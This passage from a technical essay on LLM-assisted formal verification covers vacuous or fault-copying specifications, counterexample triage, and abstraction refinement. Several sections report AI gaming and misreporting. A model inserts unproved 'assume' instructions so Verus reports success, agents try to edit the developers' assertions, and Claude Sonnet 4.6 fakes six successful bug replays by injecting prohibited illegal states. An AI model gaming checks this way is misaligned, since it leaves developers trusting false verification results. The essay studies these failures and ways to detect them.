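To measure how often a translator hides faults, researchers can plant known faults in programs, translate them, and count how many still violate their goals in the formal model. Running the original program on each counterexample would confirm that the planted fault caused it. The 3/n bound applies here too, so if 20 planted faults all survive translation, the translator could still be hiding up to about 15% of such faults. With 300, the limit falls to 1%. Imandra could test CodeLogician this way by planting six different faults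 in each of the 50 Python programs in its benchmark. However, faults in the same program may not be fully independent, and planted faults may be easier to preserve than accidental ones.

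## Does the proved goal say what was wanted?

A proof can be useless even when the formal model matches the code exactly, because the verification goal may be wrong. Some goals hold for broken programs as well as working ones, and the tool will prove those too. In the first section's terms, a proof shows that M lies inside G. This is easy to achieve if G contains nearly every behaviour, or if the goal's assumptions remove nearly every behaviour from M.

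### True theorems that constrain nothing

Consider a function that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny, preconditions follow the word `requires` and postconditions follow `ensures`. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, describe an example that looks like this in outline:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
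  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], this method returns 0. Dafny accepts it because the postcondition only rules out negative numbers. Readers may expect more from the name `MaxCorrect`, but names have no effect on the proof. A good postcondition would require that the result occurs in the list and that no element is larger. Both requirements are needed, because 3 meets only the first and 100 meets only the second.

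If the programmer deletes the `ensures` line, Dafny still checks that the method terminates and never reads past the end of the list. It reports success whether the method returns 7, 0 or a number unrelated to the list. Such a result can be valuable, as Anthropic's no-crash theorems are, as long as nobody takes it as proof that the answers are right.

A faulty precondition can make even a good postcondition worthless. Suppose a method should accept only non-empty lists whose elements all differ, and the programmer writes the second requirement as "for all positions i and j, nums[i] ≠ nums[j]". This omits the condition that i and j differ. When i equals j, it requires an element to differ from itself, so no non-empty list satisfies it. The theorem then covers no inputs, so it holds whatever the method returns.

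The choice of number type can have the same effect, as an example in *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) shows. The example starts with a correct step of mathematical reasoning that assumes 3^x = 5, which has a real solution of about 1.46. Cornish and colleagues made the step false by changing the number 45 in it to 51. When Kimina, a language model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, translated the false step, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, including the false step. When Kimina translated the original step, it correctly made x a real number.

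A goal for a system that changes over time can also concern states that the formal model never reaches. In Claude's formal model of ZooKeeper, no server processes a message from a later round. A tool would therefore prove any goal about servers that have processed one, such as "the server has discarded its votes from the old round", whatever the real servers do.

### What "verified" meant for 1,625 programs

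*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) criticised an earlier collection of verified Dafny programs because its method would accept a program whose only postcondition was the empty goal `ensures true`. People had to read the specifications to find such goals.

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often something similar happens by applying three separate checks:

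- Acceptance: Dafny accepts the program and its proof.
- Reference: at least one postcondition mentions a predicate or function from the separate specification file. A simple scan of the text finds this in under 10 milliseconds.
- Fidelity: the specification captures the requirement. Tests can provide evidence of this.

One study began with a method that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and Dafny compiles it to Python. Claude Opus 4.7 used this method to write ten solutions to each of the 164 short programming exercises in HumanEval, a standard benchmark. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 solutions. Only 86 of those had any postcondition, and about 31 referred to the separate specification. Results on two collections of harder problems were similar.

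| Benchmark | Solutions that Dafny accepted | Accepted solutions with any postcondition | Accepted solutions that refer to the separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

These figures do not show that 98% of the proofs were meaningless. The method never asked for postconditions, and the example in its prompt lists expected results instead. Dafny assumes these results during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. Opus 4.7 followed the example. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the use of the acceptance rate as a summary, not the method itself. The reference check is also purely syntactic, so it would reject an exact postcondition such as `ensures r == 2 * x` written directly in the method, but accept `MaxCorrect` above.

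The 94.7% of HumanEval solutions without any postcondition are stronger evidence, because Dafny proved no general statement about their answers. Most of the code was still good, since 92.6% of the solutions passed HumanEval's tests, but those tests are the reason to trust the answers, rather than the "verified" label.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, in which language-model agents write the specification, program and proof in Dafny, and Dafny compiles the program to Rust. VCG rejects any component that fails the reference check. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on a set of basic exercises. On harder problems from the VeriContest benchmark, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. These failures could come from a weak specification or from a mistake in the translation to Rust, the code that runs the tests, or the tests themselves, and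 the totals do not separate these causes.

The remaining 1,316 VeriContest programs were verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them also passed VeriContest's full set of checks, which compare the precondition with the intended one and run the postcondition on right and wrong outputs. A correct program satisfies weak goals as well as strong ones, so a poor specification can go unnoticed when the code is good. If somebody later changes the code and relies on the old goal to catch mistakes, it may miss some.

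### Goals that copy the fault

A specification cannot catch a fault that its author copied from the program. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested whether language models copy such faults. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three language models wrote specifications from the English requirements and the code, without being told whether the code was correct. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that each program met its specification. If the specification is faithful to the requirement, the proof should fail for a faulty program.

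Suppose a shop's rule is that orders of $50 or more ship free, but the code gives free shipping only above $50. A weak postcondition might require only that the shipping fee is never negative. A misled postcondition would require free shipping only above $50, because the language model copied the condition from the code. Frama-C can prove that the code meets either postcondition, even though a customer with a $50 order still pays for shipping. Across the three language models, Frama-C proved 185 specifications of faulty programs, of which Wang and colleagues classified 111 as misled and 74 as weak.

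Comparing these with the proofs of correct programs shows how much a proof was worth:

| Language model | Proofs for the 500 correct programs | Proofs for the 903 faulty programs | Share of all proofs that were for faulty programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 69 | 47% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 53% |

Faulty programs made up 64% of this benchmark, which is probably far more than in most projects that attempt verification. If 20% of the programs had been faulty, the share of proofs that were misleading would have been about 3.5% with GPT-5.5 and 14% with GPT-5.4-mini. A proof would then be useful evidence, especially with the stronger language model.

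A failed proof was also hard to interpret. Nearly all the faulty programs failed to get a proof, but Wang and colleagues classified the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of them. Other specifications had syntax errors, contradicted the requirement or were too complicated to assess. The true share of faithful specifications may be higher, because the classification relied on running up to 40 tests per specification and left 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications undecided.

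Giving the language models the requirement as well as the code made proofs of correct programs less common. Frama-C proved 22.7% of the specifications they wrote from the code alone and 18.5% of those they wrote from both. One problem defines a growing diamond of cells by adding a layer at each step. Given the requirement, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that followed this definition, and Frama-C could not prove it. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 from the program into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded. It would also have succeeded if the program and the postcondition had contained the same wrong formula. A higher proof rate can therefore mean that the goals are less informative.

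Revising a specification after a failed proof carries a similar risk of fitting the specification to the code instead of to what was wanted. When GPT-5.5 could revise specifications in response to Frama-C's results, the number of correct programs with a proof rose from 110 to 166, but the number of faulty programs with a faithful specification fell slightly, from 256 to 251. Both numbers rose for the other two language models, so revision does not always have this effect.

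Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, in which a language model reasons about the program step by step in English and then gives a verdict. Using it on 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 recognised 87.5% of the correct ones and 94% of the faulty ones. This distinguished correct programs from faulty ones much better than writing a formal specification, which led to proofs for only about 25% of the correct programs. Unlike an English verdict, a formal proof offers a guarantee for untested inputs, but that guarantee is relevant only if the specification is faithful.

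### Goals written from the requirement alone

A language model that isn't shown the code can't copy it, but it can still misstate the requirement. Two studies show how often that happens.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and asked them to write a precondition and a postcondition for each in Verus, a verifier for Rust. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's for 51.1%. Newer language models may do better.

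Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible errors with the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], counting from 0, the number 20 first occurs at position 1. A postcondition that only requires the returned position to hold a 20 also accepts position 3. A precondition that requires each element to be larger than the one before excludes this list, so a proof would not cover lists with repeated numbers.

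Misunderstanding the problem was not the usual cause of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong specifications. Agarwal and colleagues had comparable results on ordinary coding for 187 of the problems it specified wrongly, and it solved 153 of those in Python. Computing an answer is evidently a different skill from stating exactly which answers are acceptable.

When asked to review its own specifications, GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty ones, or about a quarter. The same misreading could have affected both the specification and the review. The result does not show how well a different language model would have judged them.

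*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) studied the translation of 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 wrote the translations. Lean accepted 87.2% of them as well formed, but two language models acting as judges found only 57.7% of all the translations faithful to the textbook. People reviewed the 67 statements that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 as real errors. Almost a quarter of the agent's translations were therefore valid Lean with the wrong meaning.

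One of these statements concerned a set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the assumptions but lacks the identity matrix, which the statement claims it contains. This makes the theorem false, so an attempt to prove it would fail and might expose the error. In another statement, a condition meant to apply to every loop in a region did not refer to the loop and was always true. An error like this can remain after a successful proof.

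Zhang and colleagues also found that letting the agent see Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed statements by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points were statements the judges rejected. The messages helped the agent write valid Lean but contained no information about the textbook's meaning.

Two newer language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did much better on the same textbooks. Without tools, they wrote well-formed statements in 94.3% and 96.0% of cases, and GPT-5.2 judged 83.3% of all statements from each model faithful. A closer review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 rejected statements, and most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. This is good evidence of progress, but nobody reviewed the statements that the judge accepted, the textbooks are public and may have been in the training data, and Opus 5.5 carried out part of the review.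 Software requirements are also usually vaguer than textbook theorems.

The drop in wrong statements makes automatic judges less useful. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the statements are wrong, 79% of its rejections point to a real error. If only 1% are wrong, 8% do, and the rest are false alarms.

### Requirements that are themselves wrong

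Most tests of translation use correct statements, which cannot reveal whether a language model repairs wrong ones. Cornish and colleagues therefore made a false version of each of 12,784 correct reasoning steps. A language model translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation. Cornish and colleagues use the term "silent correction" for when a false step is translated into a provable statement, as with 3^x = 5.

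All four language models specially trained for this kind of translation often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder sets of problems, probably because its training rewarded provable Lean. Four general-purpose language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less.

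The steps came from mathematics, so the rates do not carry over to software, but the same thing can happen to a comment in a program. It happened in Imandra's tutorial example, where the goal counted zero as positive. A literal translation of the comment would have produced 0 as a counterexample, and the programmer could then have decided whether to change the comment or the code.

### Running goals on right and wrong outputs

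People can test a postcondition before anyone tries to prove it. For the list [5, 3, 7], a postcondition for the maximum should accept 7 and reject 0, 3 and 100. `MaxCorrect` wrongly accepts all four, as would a missing postcondition. For the shop's shipping rule, testing an order of exactly $50 reveals the fault that was copied from the code into the postcondition.

Many specification languages use statements such as "for all positions i", which a computer cannot always evaluate directly. Agarwal and colleagues extended a feature of Verus that turns such statements into ordinary Rust code when they range over a limited set of values. Their tests also needed plausible wrong outputs, which the team took from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break one another's programs.

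The tests need wrong outputs because a postcondition of `true` would pass every test with a valid input and a correct output. On those tests alone, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% instead of 57.8%. The wrong outputs also have to resemble real mistakes. If −1 were the only wrong answer in the tests for the maximum, `MaxCorrect` would pass.

For software without a community of contestants, developers can produce wrong outputs by making small changes to a working program. *P$^{3}$* (2026) scores Lean specifications partly by whether they reject programs altered in this way. It first requires the specification to accept every recorded output of the original program. If the original program has a fault, this requirement would force the specification to accept the fault too.

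*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) splits the requirement into small parts and revises the specification until new adversarial tests stop revealing missing conditions. Since each condition belongs to one part of the requirement, a failed test shows which part the language model misread. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines tests, a search for trivial specifications, and checks of whether two specifications are equivalent, so that one can catch what another misses.

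Some goals have no single output to test. "Every request eventually gets an answer" concerns a whole run, and secrecy concerns what an attacker can learn from many runs. For these goals, developers can plant faults in the formal model, as Pi's instructions recommend. If the first goal still holds after they remove the step that sends the answer, then the goal as formalized doesn't require requests to be answered.

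### Checking that the assumptions can hold

Testing the postcondition won't reveal an impossible precondition, because the postcondition itself may be correct. The user can check for one separately by asking the tool to prove that no input satisfies the precondition. A counterexample is an input that the theorem covers, while a proof means that the theorem covers no inputs. In the earlier examples, the tool would prove that no non-empty list satisfies the faulty version of "all elements differ" and that no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5.

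A single example does not show that the precondition covers enough. The search task's overly strict precondition accepts [10, 20, 30], so it would pass this query even though it excludes lists with repeats. Developers can find such gaps by running the precondition on inputs they know are valid, including some recorded from the real program. They should look closely at any it rejects, since the proof does not apply to them.

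Contradictory axioms about an outside library are harder to rule out. If the tool can prove 0 = 1, the axioms contradict each other, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tool missed the proof. Checking the axioms against recorded calls to the library helps, because axioms that are all true of a real library cannot contradict one another. If a recorded call violates the axioms, at least one of them is false.

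For goals about states, the user can ask the tool to prove that a state is unreachable and again hope for a counterexample. In the ZooKeeper case, the goal would be "no server ever processes a message from a later round". A proof of this would have shown anyone who knows ZooKeeper that the model was missing that behaviour. SysMoBench's record of which actions the model checker reaches serves a similar purpose, but an action can run without reaching the combination of states that a goal concerns.

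### Goals that users can read

Testing a goal still requires someone who knows which outputs are right. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, argue that only the user can confirm that a specification matches their intent, because that intent exists only in the user's mind and in an imperfect description. They therefore want specifications that users can read without knowing how to program.

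Their system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for configuring servers from a central computer. An instruction such as "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" is ambiguous, since the file might move from the central computer to the server, the other way, or within the server. Councilman and colleagues meant a copy within the server, but all six language models they tried wrote code to copy from the central computer. Astrogator's formal queries resemble English but name the computers the file is copied from and to, so a user can see which copy the system will check for.

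Astrogator's queries leave out technical details that a user could not judge. A user writes "install numpy", and a database supplies the correct package name for each operating system. This makes the query easier to confirm, but the database becomes part of the trusted base. Other choices remain open, such as whether a program may install extra software that it needs. Astrogator can identify these choices, so a future system could ask the user about them.

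On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones. These percentages measure the verifier's performance, not how often a person would notice a wrong query. Councilman and colleagues left translating English into queries for later work.

*FlowCheck* (2026) takes a similar approach to web applications. Its language describes what users can see and do and how information moves through the application. It is less expressive than most specification languages so that people without programming experience can inspect specifications written in it. This suits rules such as who may see which page, but it would not suit a property such as Signal's forward secrecy, whose definitions only specialists can review.

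Even specialists can miss mistakes in formal statements. When three people reviewed a random sample of Lean translations for Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of them. In a separate set, most of the reviewers approved two statements that were later shown in Lean to be wrong. One was false because it lacked the assumption that a is at most b. Careful readers can overlook a missing condition because nothing in the text points to it.

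Concrete cases can make missing conditions visible. Few people reading `result >= 0` would think of the list [5, 3, 7], but anyone who sees that the goal accepts 0 as that list's maximum knows it is wrong. A tool can search for an input with two different outputs that both satisfy the postcondition. A list has only one maximum, so any such pair shows that the goal is too weak. Where there can be several right answers, as with the shortest route between two places, the user has to decide whether both outputs are acceptable.

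### A trial that would settle the question

None of these studies measures how often a complete process, with a language model, automatic checks and a human reader, proves a faulty program correct. Contest problems and textbook theorems are also more precise than most software requirements. A better trial would use requirements from real projects, each paired with a correct program and several faulty ones from the project's history. People who take no part in writing the goals would choose the programs and confirm the faults.

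Language models would write one set of goals from the requirement alone and another from the requirement and the code. The researchers would then count the proofs of faulty programs three times: before any further checks, after running the goals on right and wrong outputs and testing the assumptions, and after a person had reviewed the goals for a fixed time. They would also count the proofs of correct programs, because a process that never proves anything produces no misleading proofs.

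If the automatic checks eliminated nearly all proofs of faulty programs, most projects could reserve human review for their most important goals. If many such proofs remained until a person read the goals, "verified" should mean that someone has read them. If many remained even after that review, users would have to treat a proof from such a process as one piece of evidence about the requirement, alongside ordinary testing.

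## When is a counterexample a fault in the program?

A counterexample can mislead people as easily as a proof can, because it proves only that the formal model and the goal conflict. The conflict has four possible causes:

- The code is faulty, and the formal model reproduces the fault.
- The formal model is wrong and allows something that the code cannot do.
- The goal is wrong and forbids something that the program should do.
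- An assumption is missing. The code would fail on these values, but its callers or libraries never supply them.

A wrong goal caused a failure in libuv, a C library for network and file operations. Its developers had written an assertion, a check inside the code, that mistakenly rejected the highest valid Unicode code point. In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026) had a language-model agent prepare the function for the model checker CBMC, which found the failure. The developers' repair had corrected the assertion to match the decoding code.

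Imandra warns users that goals are rarely right the first time, and advises them to use a counterexample to refine the formal model, the goal or both. This advice suits a formal model written as a design, but if the model is a translation of existing code, someone should first run the code on the counterexample's input.

### A total of minus ten

Suppose a shop's program computes the cost of an order:

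```python
def order_total(qty, item):
    return qty * price(item)
```

The language model that translates this function leaves `price` opaque, so `price` can return any whole number. The goal is that the total is at least 0 whenever `qty` is at least 0. The tool refutes this with a quantity of 2 and a price of −5, which give a total of −10.

| Cause | What an investigation finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
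| Faulty code | `price` subtracts a $15 voucher from a $10 item | Make `price` stop at 0 |
| Wrong formal model | `price` already stops at 0, but the translation leaves this out | Translate `price` instead of leaving it opaque |
| Wrong goal | −5 is the credit for a returned crate, and the shop does pay such customers | Limit the goal to orders without returns |
| Missing assumption | `price` belongs to a supplier's library, whose documentation rules out negative prices | Add the axiom that `price(item)` is at least 0 |

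Correcting the voucher calculation doesn't change the formal model, which never contained the code of `price`. The tool will return the same counterexample until somebody translates the corrected function into the model. Adding the axiom removes the counterexample in all four cases. If the voucher calculation is the cause, the tool then proves the goal even though the program still computes a total of −10.

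### Running the code on the counterexample

A developer can usually tell the causes apart in four steps:

1. Translate the values back into the source language. If a value has no equivalent there, such as three billion for a Java `int`, the counterexample is spurious.
2. Run the code on those values and check whether it breaks the goal.
3. If it doesn't, compare each step of the run with the formal model. The first difference shows what to correct in the model.
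4. If it does, find out whether a real caller can produce these values. If none can, an assumption is missing. If one can, either the code or the goal is wrong.

In the shop example, −5 is the result of `price`, not an input, so the developer has to look for an actual item with a negative price. Replacing `price` with a stand-in that returns −5 would always produce −10, but that would test only the multiplication.

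Running the code cannot show whether the program is faulty or the goal is wrong. The database MongoDB, for example, copies data using a variant of the Raft protocol, and a standard goal for Raft requires committed entries to be on disk. To save time, users can configure MongoDB to report an entry as committed once most servers hold it in memory. A counterexample to the standard goal would therefore replay on the real database, although the developers chose this behaviour. Cheng and colleagues report that Specula found this decision in MongoDB's revision history and wrote a weaker goal.

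*Explaining Counterexamples with Giant-Step Assertion Checking* (Becker, Lourenço and Marché, 2021) automates part of the procedure for Why3. The method runs the program twice on the counterexample. The first run is ordinary, while the second skips the code inside function calls and loops and takes their results from the counterexample. In the paper's example, a function sets x to n + 1, but its postcondition requires only that x be greater than n. Another function calls it with n = 2 and asserts that x is now 3. The solver's counterexample has x = 4, which the postcondition allows. The assertion holds in the ordinary run, where x is 3, but fails in the second, where x is 4, so the code is correct and the postcondition is too weak.

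The method could not yet categorise 154 of the 247 checks in a test suite. Among the rest, it identified 57 violations by the code and 14 wrong counterexamples, and narrowed another 22 to either faulty code or a weak annotation.

A published CodeLogician result illustrates why it is worth running the code. Lin and colleagues also tried to prove that the payment-netting program with the rounding errors never increases anyone's exposure. ImandraX returned a counterexample with a single trade of −10,834, in which the payer and the receiver both have an empty name. They calculate a net exposure of 21,668 against a gross exposure of 10,834, and treat this as a failure to reject negative amounts.

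In the printed Python function, the payer and receiver share one entry because their names are the same. The function adds 10,834 to that entry and then subtracts it, which leaves 0. With two different names, the net exposure would be 21,668 whether the trade was -10,834 or +10,834, because the calculation uses absolute values. Rejecting negative amounts may well be sensible, but the printed calculation doesn't establish that they caused the failure.

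### Finding a caller that can reach the failure

A function can fail on values that no caller ever passes to it. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a C function that reads four bytes from an address. A language model proposes the precondition that the address is not null. The model checker then returns a counterexample in which the address has fewer than four readable bytes, so the function reads past the end. Every caller in the project checks the length first, so the precondition should also require four readable bytes.

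But other programs can call this function, and one of them could pass a shorter piece of data. If one did, the fault would lie in the function or in its caller, depending on what the library requires of its users.

Sun and colleagues built a system, BMC-Agent, that investigates such cases automatically. Language models write the preconditions and postconditions, and CBMC checks the code itself. When CBMC returns a counterexample, BMC-Agent tests it in four stages:

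- It puts back the real code of any function that a summary had replaced and checks whether the failure remains.
- It works upwards through the callers and asks a solver whether each one can pass on the required values. It checks each link separately, so a chain of possible links doesn't prove that one run can follow them all.
- A language model writes a program that starts from the highest caller in the chain, and BMC-Agent compiles and runs it.
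- An audit, partly by a language model, considers whether the failure could happen in the deployed system, or needs something like an impossible hardware state.

On 47 functions from an operating system, the full process found 11 confirmed faults. It found only 7 without the third stage, which runs the code.

A counterexample may also begin in the middle of a run. Lin and colleagues checked a trading program based on an extended version of the London Stock Exchange's rules. The goal was to show that an auction never completes at the moment an order expires. In the counterexample, both are due at time 2700, but one rule postpones the expiry to 2701 and another postpones the auction to the same time. Each rule works on its own, and a tester could easily miss the combination. But the run starts at time 2699, in a state that only has to pass basic validity checks. To confirm the fault, a developer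 would also need a sequence of events that leads from the program's opening state to this one.

### Assumptions that silence the tool

Adding an assumption removes behaviours from the formal model. Any counterexample that remains was there before, so a new assumption cannot create a false alarm, but it can hide a real fault in the program. *Quokka* (2025) uses this rule to assess facts that language models suggest for proofs. A goal that fails with the suggested fact assumed also fails without it.

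Sun and colleagues set four conditions for adding an assumption after a spurious counterexample:

- It excludes that counterexample.
- It still leaves some possible input or result, so the proof is not vacuous.
- Any other counterexample it removes is also known to be spurious.
- No known caller violates it, or, if it describes a called function, no run of that function does.

The axiom that prices are at least 0 meets the first two conditions, since it excludes −5 and allows 0. Whether it meets the last condition depends on the code of `price`, and the voucher calculation violates the axiom. BMC-Agent checks the last condition with a solver, and it rejected 95 proposed additions over 611 rounds of revision. It doesn't enforce the third condition, because that would require knowing every counterexample the tool has not yet reported.

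If nobody can inspect `price`, the axiom becomes part of the trusted base. If the supplier later introduced negative prices, the proof would no longer apply. A programmer can avoid this dependence by making `order_total` stop with an error when it receives a negative price. The formal model then includes that check and needs no axiom.

Language models sometimes write proofs that assume what they are supposed to prove. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a proof for a function that should report whether every number in a list is below a threshold. Just before the function returns "true", the language model inserted an instruction to assume that every number is below the threshold. The verifier, Verus, accepts such instructions without proof, so it reported success.

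Software can detect these additions by comparing the program before and after the language model's work. The checks in *TLA-Verus* (2026) reject any new instruction of this kind, even one hidden inside a macro, a shorthand that expands into other code. In the study that covered libuv, agents also tried to change the developers' assertions, which were the goals, but Shanmuganathan and colleagues had allowed them to write only in a separate folder. Such restrictions prevent unauthorised changes, but a person must still judge plausible assumptions, such as the one about prices.

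### Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues' method for removing spurious counterexamples also works on programs. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010), in *SLAM2*, describe a version that Microsoft used on Windows device drivers, the programs that control hardware. It applies to ordinary C code such as this:

```c
x = y;
x = x + 1;
if (a > 0) a = a + 1;
if (x == y + 2) error();
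```

The goal is that the program never calls `error`. SLAM2 proceeds as follows:

1. It builds a simplified program with the same branches as the C code. Instead of numbers, this program keeps track of a few yes-or-no facts. Suppose it starts with none, so that both outcomes of every `if` are possible.
2. A model checker searches the simplified program and finds a path to `error`.
3. SLAM2 checks whether the C code can follow that path. After the two assignments, x equals y + 1, but `error` requires x to equal y + 2. No value of y makes both true, so the counterexample is spurious.
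4. SLAM2 adds the fact "x equals y + 2" to the simplified program. It computes from the assignments that this fact is false when the program reaches the last line.
5. The model checker searches again, finds no path to `error`, and the goal is proved.

If the C code could have followed the path in step 3, SLAM2 would have reported a fault. The loop may also run forever or stop making progress, and then the user gets no useful result.

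SLAM2's fixed rules keep every path of the C code in the first simplified program, and each refinement removes only paths that a solver has shown to be impossible, so a proof found after many rounds still applies to the C code. A language model's translation has neither guarantee. If it omits a behaviour, such as the ZooKeeper servers' processing of messages from later rounds, refinement cannot restore it.

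The guarantees hold only if the tool is correct. While developing SLAM2, Ball and colleagues found that the original SLAM sometimes left out real transitions and reported proofs it should not have. They also warn that a path the C code can follow may still be a false alarm, because the goal or the description of Windows may be wrong. SLAM2 reduced false alarms, including these cases and runs without a useful result, from 25.7% to under 4% for one widely used class of drivers.

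Shanmuganathan and colleagues show how to regain part of the guarantee when a language model writes the summaries of called functions. In their example, the summarized function usually returns a number between 0 and a fixed limit, but returns a negative number for the smallest 16-bit integer. A summary that omits this exception would hide a real fault. A "soundness guard" therefore checks that the summary allows everything the original function does, while a "precision guard" uses spurious counterexamples to make the summary more exact. The precision guard prevented 11 false reports in their tests on libuv and curl. The soundness guard works only if the original code is available and the verifier can finish the check.

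### Runs that are hard to replay

A counterexample for a program with several threads has to include the order of events. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025) defines a format in which a counterexample fixes every choice the program leaves open, so another tool can follow the run step by step. Reproducing that order on a real machine is harder because the operating system decides when each thread runs.

To force the order of steps, Specula's agents start with the system's public interface, then add pauses between calls, then recreate conditions such as a value left behind by a crash. If these fail, they insert pauses into the system's own code. They are not allowed to change its logic or put it directly into an illegal state. A pause only delays a step, so a failure that appears with pauses could also occur without them if the operating system delayed the same thread.

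Cheng and colleagues used this method on libgomp, a library in the GCC compiler that runs parallel programs. Threads in a group wait for one another at a point called a barrier. If a thread outside the group finishes a task after all the others have gone to sleep, it wakes one of them but doesn't record that work remains. The woken thread can then go back to sleep, and the program hangs. This fault had been in libgomp since 2021. A precisely timed pause in the outside thread made the program hang on every run, and a developer confirmed the fault.

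A failed replay doesn't show that a counterexample is spurious, because the pauses may have been in the wrong places. A successful replay also needs checking if an agent wrote it. When Cheng and colleagues ran Specula with the weaker language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the replay stage. Sonnet identified 33 as false, but faked successful replays of the other six by putting illegal states into the running system, which its instructions prohibited. The stronger Opus 4.8 did not do this.

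### Stuck proofs and searches that find nothing

Sometimes a tool neither proves a goal nor returns a counterexample. The program may be faulty, a contract may be too weak for the proof, or the prover may need a further argument. *Your Proof Fails?* (2015) uses testing to separate these cases. If a test violates the goal, more work on the proof is pointless. If a contract is too weak, the developer needs to strengthen it. Otherwise, the developer can add intermediate steps or try another prover.

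Becker and colleagues illustrate the difference between a faulty program and an incomplete proof with a program that computes whole-number square roots. A proof about its loop needs invariants, statements that are true before and after every pass. When they changed a plus sign to a minus sign, an ordinary run on the input 4 violated an invariant, so the code was faulty. When they instead deleted an invariant, the proof also failed, but the program still returned the correct answer, 1. The remaining invariants did not rule out the wrong answer 0, so the proof was incomplete but the program was not at fault.

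Developers who read only the counterexamples can miss faults, because an unfinished proof can also conceal one. In *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (2025), a language model formalised server code with 11 planted bugs. Counterexamples exposed eight of them. The other three affected theorems that the system could neither prove nor refute.

A search that ends without a counterexample covers only the runs it explored. Half of the bugs that Specula found by model checking had counterexamples of at least nine steps, so a search limited to eight would have missed them. About a tenth needed 18 or more, and nobody knows how many deeper bugs Specula itself missed. After curl's developers fixed two known bugs, CBMC no longer found a violation in either place, but it could not prove that the assertions always hold, so the correct report in both cases was "unknown".

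### How many counterexamples are real

Two teams have published confirmation rates for systems in which language models wrote the formal model or the contracts. Specula comes closest to the question because its language models write the whole formal model. Specula confirmed 47.5% of violations as real bugs. Another 48.8% came from a wrong formal model or goal, and Specula left the remaining 3.7% for users to judge, including 1.0% that its agents thought were real but could not reproduce. These shares exclude violations that Specula had already handled while repairing its models, so they don't describe the violations found in a language model's first draft.

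BMC-Agent's figures come from VibeOS, an operating system that people wrote with substantial help from language models. CBMC returned 3,670 counterexamples for VibeOS's 600 functions, and grouping the repeats left 785. After all the tests, BMC-Agent reported 43 possible bugs, and Sun and colleagues confirmed 21 (49%) by reading the source code. This rate is close to Specula's but measures something different, because CBMC checked the real code and only the contracts came from language models.

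*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) measured bug detection instead. The Python checker CrossHair could find 19 real bugs with correct contracts, and it found 14 of them with contracts written by language models. Lin and colleagues describe individual counterexamples from CodeLogician but do not report what share were confirmed as faults in the program.

To compare translators fairly, researchers would need to keep every counterexample from the first draft of the formal model on, including those that later revisions remove. People who had no part in building the tools would run the original code on each counterexample and assign it to one of the four causes, or mark it as unresolved after a fixed time. The results would show how often each translator's counterexamples come from faults in the program.

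The same records would show which real faults the tools had hidden. These are the cases where a tool removed a counterexample by revising the model, weakening the goal or adding an assumption, but the reviewers traced that counterexample to the code. If this almost never happened, developers could read only the final reports and let agents sort counterexamples on their own. If it happened often, a person should approve every such change before the tool runs again.

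## What do tests generated from a formal model show?

Developers can have a tool generate tests from a formal model without stating any goal. Each test gives a function one input and compares the result with an expected output. Unlike a proof about a translation, a test can run on the real code. But a passing test covers only one input, and it shows that the code is correct for that input only if the expected output is right. In CodeLogician, both the inputs and the expected outputs come from the formal model.

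### How the tool divides the inputs

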